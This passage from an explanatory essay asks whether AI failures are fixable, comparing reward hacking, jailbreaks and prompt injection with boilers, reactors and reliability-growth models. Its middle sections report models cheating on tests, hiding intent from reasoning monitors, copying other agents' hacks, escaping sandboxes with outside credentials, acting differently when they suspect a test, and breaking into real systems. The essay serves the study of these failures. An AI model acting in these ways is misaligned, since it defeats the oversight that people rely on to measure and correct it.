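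The remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating on these tests was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to disregard its developers' wishes in general only when it has been told not to cheat. Inoculation may also hide some of the other misbehaviour rather than remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common interventions, a model can still misbehave in this way when the context contains certain triggers, and tests without those triggers would miss it.

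### Cheating in tests

The AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and reported the results in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. The Institute counted a model as cheating when it broke the rules or went outside the task, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test.

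All five models sometimes cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimum rates, since the Institute's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. A configuration error made one test impossible, and the model that took it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's own systems.

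The Institute tested finished products and found that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. It infers that the details of training matter, not just capability. IBM Research reports that exploits became more frequent as models became more capable, but it trained models in environments with planted loopholes.

Asking the models about their behaviour did not reliably expose the cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can lead a model to hide it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in the reasoning.

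Developers' own figures show some improvement. Two sets of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4a* and *Reward Hacking*, compare it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that nobody could complete honestly:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
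| Impossible tasks on a graphical interface | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every case and was much better at following the instruction. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models hack in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists, but they are useful for comparing models.

### Cheating that spreads

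Most such tests examine one agent at a time. Vaid's 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, suggest that testing agents singly misses part of the problem. In some experiments, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

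Cheats spread among agents even when they were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. This may be because a cheat shows other agents a program that passes the faulty test, which no honest program can do. Agents also cheated more often when they appeared to have permission. Of 68 lone agents whose instructions said that programs that pass the tests are accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such statement in their instructions.

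Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. After three more rounds, the share of all agents that cheated had risen from 11 to 30 per cent, or to only 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

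None of this involved further training, so a model's rate of cheating is not fixed, and one test cannot establish it. The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so current methods can produce a model that resists cheating in this situation. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5, so one experiment is not enough to rank developers.

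### From 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent

The largest reported improvement is in a related kind of rule-breaking, reaching outside a sandbox, which is a computing environment meant to be closed off from everything else. When Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 per cent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports the improvement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, as the same underlying model with added safeguards, so the result matters beyond the few organisations with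 access to Mythos.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that somebody is probably testing it, can change how the model behaves, which makes it hard to tell whether a thirteenfold fall reflects a successful repair. IBM Research produced a simple version of the effect by training models on prompts in different styles. The models learned to refuse harmful requests written in the style of a test and to comply when the same kind of request looked like ordinary use.

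Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of scenarios. If it breaks the rules at rate *t* when it is suspicious and at rate *u* when it is not, the test measures

*at* + (1 − *a*)*u*

whereas developers mostly want to know *u*. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. That was a different test, but suppose the same share applied to the sandbox. If the model never broke the rules when suspicious, a measured rate of 3.1 per cent would mean that it broke them in about 78 per cent of the remaining scenarios. If suspicion made no difference, *u* would be 3.1 per cent. The measured rate alone cannot distinguish these cases.

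Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, so some of the fall may come from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 may have been suspicious too, and if both models had been equally suspicious, the fall would still be good evidence of improvement.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test developers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. A model that treats a sandbox as a game might similarly break rules there that it would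 respect in real work, which would make it seem more dangerous than it is.

Testers could compare how a model behaves when it seems to suspect a test with how it behaves when it does not, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Monitoring real use avoids this problem, though serious opportunities to cheat may be too rare there to estimate how often the model takes them. If developers train a model to pass the sandbox test, or choose between versions of a model by their scores on it, the score becomes another proxy, and a model can improve it by learning to recognise sandboxes.

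### Patches and pressure

Reward hacking may be a failure of an immature technology, since people have found a fix for nearly every hack they have understood. Better rewards, tighter environments and automated repair have all worked to some extent, and differences in reward hacking between models of similar capability suggest that careful training reduces it. On this view, reward hacking is a large set of bugs that developers are gradually fixing.

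The opposing view is that patches leave the cause in place. Training still pushes the model towards whatever scores best, so removing one hack makes the model more likely to learn the next highest-scoring one, as the StarCraft agents showed. Each new model also repeats the search for high scores during training, and is better able to find flaws that its designers overlooked.

Both views are right, one about individual hacks and the other about a class of systems. Developers can usually fix a particular hack, but no list of patches removes the pressure to hack from systems trained intensively on a score that omits something the developers want. A system trained to prove given mathematical statements is outside this class if a computer checks every step, because the score and the goal are then almost the same. The remaining problems are mainly bugs in the checker. No comparable check exists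 for whether an answer is helpful or a program is well designed.

The residual rate of reward hacking depends on how much the score omits and how hard developers optimize for it, so the pressure alone does not determine it. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy for much of the training, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Developers who stop before that point get most of the benefit with little of the hacking, but they need a measure of the true reward that the training has not exploited to know when to stop.

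## Signs that separated fixable failures from lasting ones

Engineers who have to decide whether to go on repairing a failure cannot wait to see how the story ends. They need signs that are visible early and point the right way. Six candidates come up again and again in the cases so far:

- *A known cause.* The failure looks fixable if people can change the cause without losing what makes the system useful, and lasting if they cannot.
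- *Repairs that hold* in adaptive tests.
- *A failure rate that falls towards zero* and not towards a floor.
- *Improvement with capability*, so that more powerful versions fail less.
- *A working variant* that does the same job without the flaw.
- *A proof or physical law* showing that the failure must persist, with assumptions that hold for the real system.

The table gives the reading of each sign at a date when the outcome was still unknown. "Unclear" means the evidence was missing or conflicting, and "wrong" means later events contradicted the reading. The readings are judgements, and some look easier in hindsight than they were.

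| Case and date | Known cause | Repairs | Failure rate | Capability | Variant | Proof or law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers, 1840 | fixable | lasting (wrong) | lasting (wrong) | lasting (wrong) | unclear | none | Fixed |
| Airship hulls in storms, 1933 | lasting | lasting | unclear | lasting | fixable | lasting | Abandoned, never settled |
| Comet cabin, April 1954 | unclear | lasting (wrong) | unclear | unclear | unclear | none | Fixed |
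| Chernobyl-type instability, 1986 | fixable | unclear | unclear | unclear | fixable | none | Reduced |
| Heat in shut-down reactors, 2011 | lasting | unclear | unclear | lasting | lasting | lasting | Lasting, contained |
| SQL injection, 2009 | fixable | fixable | lasting (wrong) | unclear | fixable | none | Rare in websites |
| Memory errors, 2019 | fixable | lasting (in C and C++) | lasting (in C and C++) | unclear | fixable | none | Rare in Rust |
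| Perceptrons, 1969 | fixable | lasting (wrong) | unclear | unclear | unclear | lasting (one layer) | Overcome with more layers |
| Hallucination, 2026 | unclear | fixable | unclear | unclear | fixable | lasting (base models) | Open |
| Adversarial images, 2026 | unclear | lasting | lasting | lasting | unclear | none | Open |
| Go programs, 2024 | unclear | lasting | unclear | lasting | fixable (people) | none | Open |
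| Jailbreaks, 2026 | lasting | unclear | fixable | unclear | unclear | lasting (safety training alone) | Open |
| Prompt injection, 2026 | lasting | unclear | fixable | unclear | fixable (actions set in advance) | lasting (claims nobody can check) | Open |
| Reward hacking, 2026 | lasting | unclear | unclear | unclear | fixable (checkable proofs) | lasting (incomplete scores) | Open |

### Signs that misled

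The failure rate was the easiest sign to see but the least reliable. Boiler explosions and SQL injection attacks both increased for years, and anyone who trusted those figures would have given up on two fixable failures. These were counts, which rose partly because people were using more boilers and databases. But even a correct rate mostly reflects how hard people have tried to fix the problem so far, and they had not tried very hard to fix SQL injection. A good safety record can also mislead, as Concorde's did for 24 years.

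Failed repairs also made the problems with boilers, the Comet and multilayer neural networks look harder to fix than they were. The second Comet crash showed only that the engineers had missed the cause, and most of the image-classifier defences that testers broke in 2018 had hidden the vulnerability without fixing it. A repair that survives an adaptive test is much better evidence about whether a problem can be fixed than one that fails, because a bad repair can fail on a fixable problem. The failed repairs for memory errors were a correct sign of a lasting problem in C and C++, but not in software in general.

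A technology's capability does little to distinguish fixable failures from lasting ones. Boilers became more dangerous as pressures rose, then almost stopped exploding at pressures many times higher. Superhuman Go programs still lost to weak opponents, and more capable language models are only slightly harder to jailbreak. Waiting for better models is therefore unlikely to be enough. Somebody has to work on the failure itself, and that may be true whether or not it can be fixed.

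Proofs misled people only when applied too widely. For example, Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold, and only their conjecture about networks with more layers was wrong.

The known cause was the most reliable sign. It correctly separated fixable failures from lasting ones in all six settled cases where anyone could identify it. That was not always easy, since few people on the rivers in 1840 had heard of the Franklin Institute's findings. Knowing the cause is also not enough, because people must be able to change it and keep the useful part of the technology. Physicists understand why a reactor stays hot after it shuts down, but they cannot remove that cause and still have a working reactor.

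A variant that avoided the failure was nearly as good a sign that the failure was fixable, provided the variant did the same job. Low-pressure boilers seldom exploded, but they could not drive a light steamboat against a strong current. Java programs had few memory errors, but Java was too slow for much of an operating system. The *Graf Zeppelin* is a doubtful case because its captains could wait for good weather.

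### Duane's falling curve

Reliability engineers have a mathematical way of describing how failures decline as people test and repair a machine. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of methods used by the US Department of Defense, traces it to observations that James Duane published in 1964. Duane was following test programmes for fairly complex aircraft accessories. When he plotted the total number of failures *N* against the total hours of testing *T*, with both axes logarithmic, the points lay roughly on a straight line. That means

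*N* = *K* × *T*^*b*

where *K* and *b* are constants for the machine and its test programme. The current failure rate is the slope of this curve:

rate = *bK* × *T*^(*b* − 1)

If *b* is 1, the failure rate never changes. If *b* is 0.6, the rate falls to 10^(−0.4), or about 40 per cent, of its earlier value after ten times as much testing. A machine that has failed 10 times in its first 1,000 hours is failing 6 times per 1,000 hours at the end of them, and 2.4 times per 1,000 hours after 10,000 hours.

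The decline slows because testing finds the most common causes of failure first. Repairing those removes most of the failures, and the rarer causes found later each account for fewer. With *b* at 0.6, cutting the rate tenfold takes about 316 times as much testing, and cutting it a thousandfold takes about 32 million times as much. According to *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* (Jones, 2022), 1 − *b* usually lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so ten times the testing cuts the rate to between 63 and 25 per cent of its earlier value.

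For any *b* below 1, Duane's curve eventually falls as close to zero as anyone likes. An engineer who fits it to the data has therefore assumed from the start that the failure has no floor. Jones objects that in practice improvement usually stops once the rate is low enough, and that rare or uncorrectable failures then continue at a constant rate. He adds a constant *c* for the failures that nobody corrects:

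*N*/*T* = *a*/*T*^*α* + *c*

Here *N*/*T* is the average rate so far, and *a* and *α* describe the part that declines.

Early data are a poor guide to whether a failure rate has a floor. The next table compares the current failures per 1,000 hours of two imaginary machines, one that follows Duane's curve with *b* at about 0.715 and one that has a floor of 2.

| Hours of testing | No floor | Floor of 2 |
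|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

After 10,000 hours the machines are indistinguishable, and after 100,000 the gap between them is still small compared with the usual uncertainty. Quanterion's *Models Commonly Used to Measure Reliability Growth* gives an example in which the estimated time between failures is 209 hours, with an 80 per cent confidence interval from 126 to 386. A failure rate heading for zero is a good sign that the failure is fixable, but no one can recognise the trend until most of the fixing is done.

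### Repaired and unrepaired causes

Larry Crow, who gave Duane's curve its standard statistical form, also developed a projection method that looks at the causes separately. Engineers sort the causes into those they will leave alone, called type A, and those they will repair, called type B. They then estimate how effective the repairs are. If *d* is the share of type B failures that the repairs prevent, the lowest rate the programme can reach is

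*A* + (1 − *d*) × *B*

where *A* and *B* are the failure rates from the two groups before any repair.

Suppose a machine fails 10 times per 1,000 hours. Two of these failures have causes that nobody will remove, and repairs prevent 70 per cent of the other 8. The lowest failure rate the machine can reach is then 2 + 0.3 × 8, or 4.4 per 1,000 hours. If the customer requires 4, more testing of this kind will never achieve it. Repairs that were 90 per cent effective would lower the limit to 2.8, and perfect repairs would lower it to 2.

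The machine reaches 4.4 only when testers have found every type B cause. If the causes they have found account for only 4 of the 8 failures, the present rate is 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 4, or 7.2. The National Research Council warns that estimates that ignore undiscovered causes are too optimistic. The value of *d* is another weak point, because it comes from past data or expert opinion.

Crow's limit is a residual failure rate, and it is little help in identifying which failures are inherent. Type A includes both causes that nobody can remove and causes that are too expensive to remove. A design change can also eliminate the type B part of the limit, as writing new code in Rust did for nearly all of that part in the case of memory errors.

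### Opponents and yearly replacements

These models treat failures as random events in ordinary use. The National Research Council notes that this assumption already fits software a little poorly, because a program does the same thing every time it gets the same input. The randomness comes from which inputs users happen to supply.

The failure rate in ordinary use doesn't measure how reliably an attacker can make a system fail, because an attacker doesn't trigger flaws at random. If a system has 1,000 flaws and ordinary use triggers each one once in 10 million tries, the system fails about once in 10,000 uses. Repairing 900 of the flaws reduces that to once in 100,000. An attacker may then need about ten times as long to find one of the remaining 100 flaws, but after finding it can make the system fail on every try.

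An opponent also makes the estimate of *d* less reliable. A repair may be almost perfect against the attacks that prompted it, but the attacker then looks for something it does not cover, as the new Go opponents did. For Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection, *d* depended almost entirely on whether the attacks were adapted to the model.

Reliability growth models also assume that nothing changes between tests except the repairs. In an example from the National Research Council, testers run a system in the cold, fix the faults they find, and then run it in the heat. Its reliability may appear to fall although it has fewer faults. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* says that Crow's version of Duane's model is meant for tracking progress within one phase of testing, not across phases. The Council's panel did not support using such models to forecast reliability without thorough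 validation, and expected validation to show that their forecasts regularly fail beyond the very near future.

Developers of language models replace the whole model at least once a year. Suppose a year of testing and repair cuts a model's failure rate to 40 per cent of its starting level, and the next model brings new causes that add 6 failures per 1,000 uses. A model that starts at 10 failures per 1,000 uses falls to 4, and its successor starts at 10 again. To an outsider, the failure would look permanent, even though every cause is fixable. If each new model added only 0.6, the starting rate would settle at 1. Airliner makers have kept this addition small by changing their designs slowly. While AI models keep changing this fast, a plateau in their failure rate is therefore weak evidence of an inherent flaw.

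### Safety that comes from weakness

An immature technology can also look safer than it is. The good record of eighteenth-century boilers didn't show how riveted iron would behave at 150 psi, and SQL injection did little damage when few websites had a full database. Boiler failures and SQL injection both turned out to be fixable, but a lasting failure could stay hidden in the same way.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considers the danger that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions and cause a catastrophe. METR's best guess in October was that the risk had been low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed. But it thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's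 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

A rough calculation shows why the reason matters. Let *c* be the chance that a model is able to cause some disaster, *m* the chance that a model with that ability would try, and *s* the chance that the safeguards would then fail to stop it. The risk is

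*c* × *m* × *s*

With *c* at 0.001, *m* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.5, the risk is one in 20,000. If *c* alone rises to 0.5, the risk becomes one in 40, or 500 times higher. Years without a disaster while *c* is tiny would provide almost no evidence about *m* or *s*.

Anthropic's assessment of risk depends partly on what its models can do. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the limited capabilities of earlier models. Limited capabilities may not keep risk low for much longer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from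 the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Developers can try to measure *m* directly by testing how models behave when they have a chance to misbehave. However, METR (2026) warned in a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that evaluation awareness may weaken such results. This doesn't establish that misalignment is a lasting failure, but it does mean that a record of few incidents with weak models cannot show whether it is.

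### Constant's presumptive anomaly

If a failure is still hidden, people can only foresee it from theory. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant used the term *presumptive anomaly* for cases where the existing technology still works well, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that a radically different technology will do much better. He contrasted this with a functional failure, where engineers have already run into the technology's limits.

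His main example was the aircraft propeller. The tip of a propeller moves faster than the aircraft, because it spins as well as travelling forward. If the aircraft flies at speed *v*, and a propeller of diameter *D* turns *n* times a second, the tip moves at

√(*v*² + (π*nD*)²)

The tip of a propeller 3 metres across, turning 25 times a second, moves through the air at 280 metres per second when the aircraft flies at 150 metres per second. When the aircraft flies at 250 metres per second, or about 560 miles per hour, the tip reaches 344 metres per second, slightly above the speed of sound at sea level. Air resists a blade much more strongly near that speed, so the engine wastes a growing share of its power.

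Few aircraft in the early 1930s flew fast enough for the limits of piston aircraft to matter much. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* credits a handful of inventors with foreseeing what higher speeds would mean for the conventional piston engine. Britain and Germany developed the turbojet independently. The United States had an excellent turbocharger, which kept piston engines improving by pumping extra air into them. This apparent advantage nearly became a misfortune because it made the turbojet seem less urgent. A technology's limit can stay hidden because repairs keep improving its performance, or because it is still too weak to reach the limit. The inventors were right about the piston engine's limit. A German piston aircraft reached 469 miles per hour in 1939, and the record for such aircraft has risen by only about 13 per cent since.

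The same period produced a false alarm. A participant quoted by NASA recalled that around 1941 designers were "rather frantic" about unexpected trouble near the speed of sound and thought aerodynamic theory had failed. In October 1947 the rocket-powered Bell X-1 flew faster than sound, so the trouble lay in the aircraft of the day rather than in supersonic flight itself. The inventors had been right because they reasoned from a tested theory to a limit on one specific device, whereas the designers had inferred too much from repeated bad experiences.

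Of the older cases, the argument about airship hulls is the closest to a presumptive anomaly. Nine months before R101 crashed, its designer worked out that the ship was unsuitable for its intended service. Watt's warning about high-pressure steam, by contrast, seems to have rested on the metal and workmanship he knew.

The best candidates for lasting failures in machine learning are those described by Wolf and colleagues' theorem about jailbreaks and Skalse and colleagues' theorem about proxies, since both should persist as models improve. Aerodynamicists could calculate the forces on a propeller and check them in a wind tunnel, but nobody has a comparably tested theory of how large trained models behave. It is therefore less certain whether these theorems describe real systems and how much harm they imply.

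Constant was also studying a revolution that succeeded. Engineers must sometimes have predicted limits that never arrived, but historians are less likely to study those cases.

### Missing technologies

Defending AI by listing once-feared technologies that are still in use is an example of *survivorship bias*, the error of treating the cases that passed some selection as if they were all the cases. In a public debate in 2023, LeCun answered warnings about AI by recalling that people had once feared writing, the printing press, trains and computers. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar point that year with the example of fire. Fears about technologies that turned out acceptable will naturally look exaggerated. These examples leave out the pesticides and food additives that regulators banned because the fears were justified.

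Looking only at technologies still in use can greatly overstate how many early failures were fixable. Suppose 100 technologies have alarming early failures, and 40 of these failures are fixable. If people keep 90 per cent of the technologies with fixable failures and 10 per cent of the others, 36 with fixable failures and 6 without will survive. Fixable failures then make up 86 per cent of the cases among the 42 survivors, compared with 40 per cent among the original 100.

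Studying only disasters creates the opposite bias. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, the Bhopal chemical leak and the *Challenger* space shuttle. They argue that the hazards were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons, so these were not freak accidents. They conclude that people can reduce such risks but never solve them. The warnings were real, but we cannot tell from a list of disasters how often similar warnings were not followed by one, and the list leaves out technologies whose failures people solved.

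The cases compared here only partly avoid these biases. They include an abandoned technology, a disputed one (nuclear power), and several failures whose outcome is still open. But most of the settled failures were repaired, and the only one that clearly lasted is the heat in reactors, which engineers expected from the start. The share of failures that were repaired is therefore not a reliable estimate of how likely AI's failures are to be fixed.

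The findings about misleading signs are the most secure, because a single counterexample shows that a sign can mislead, however the cases were chosen. The finding that a known, changeable cause points to a fixable failure is less secure. People rarely repair a failure without understanding it, so repaired failures will nearly always have known causes that someone could change. A better test would be technologies whose makers understood the cause and believed they could change it, but never managed to. Such projects tend to end quietly, and airships may be an example.
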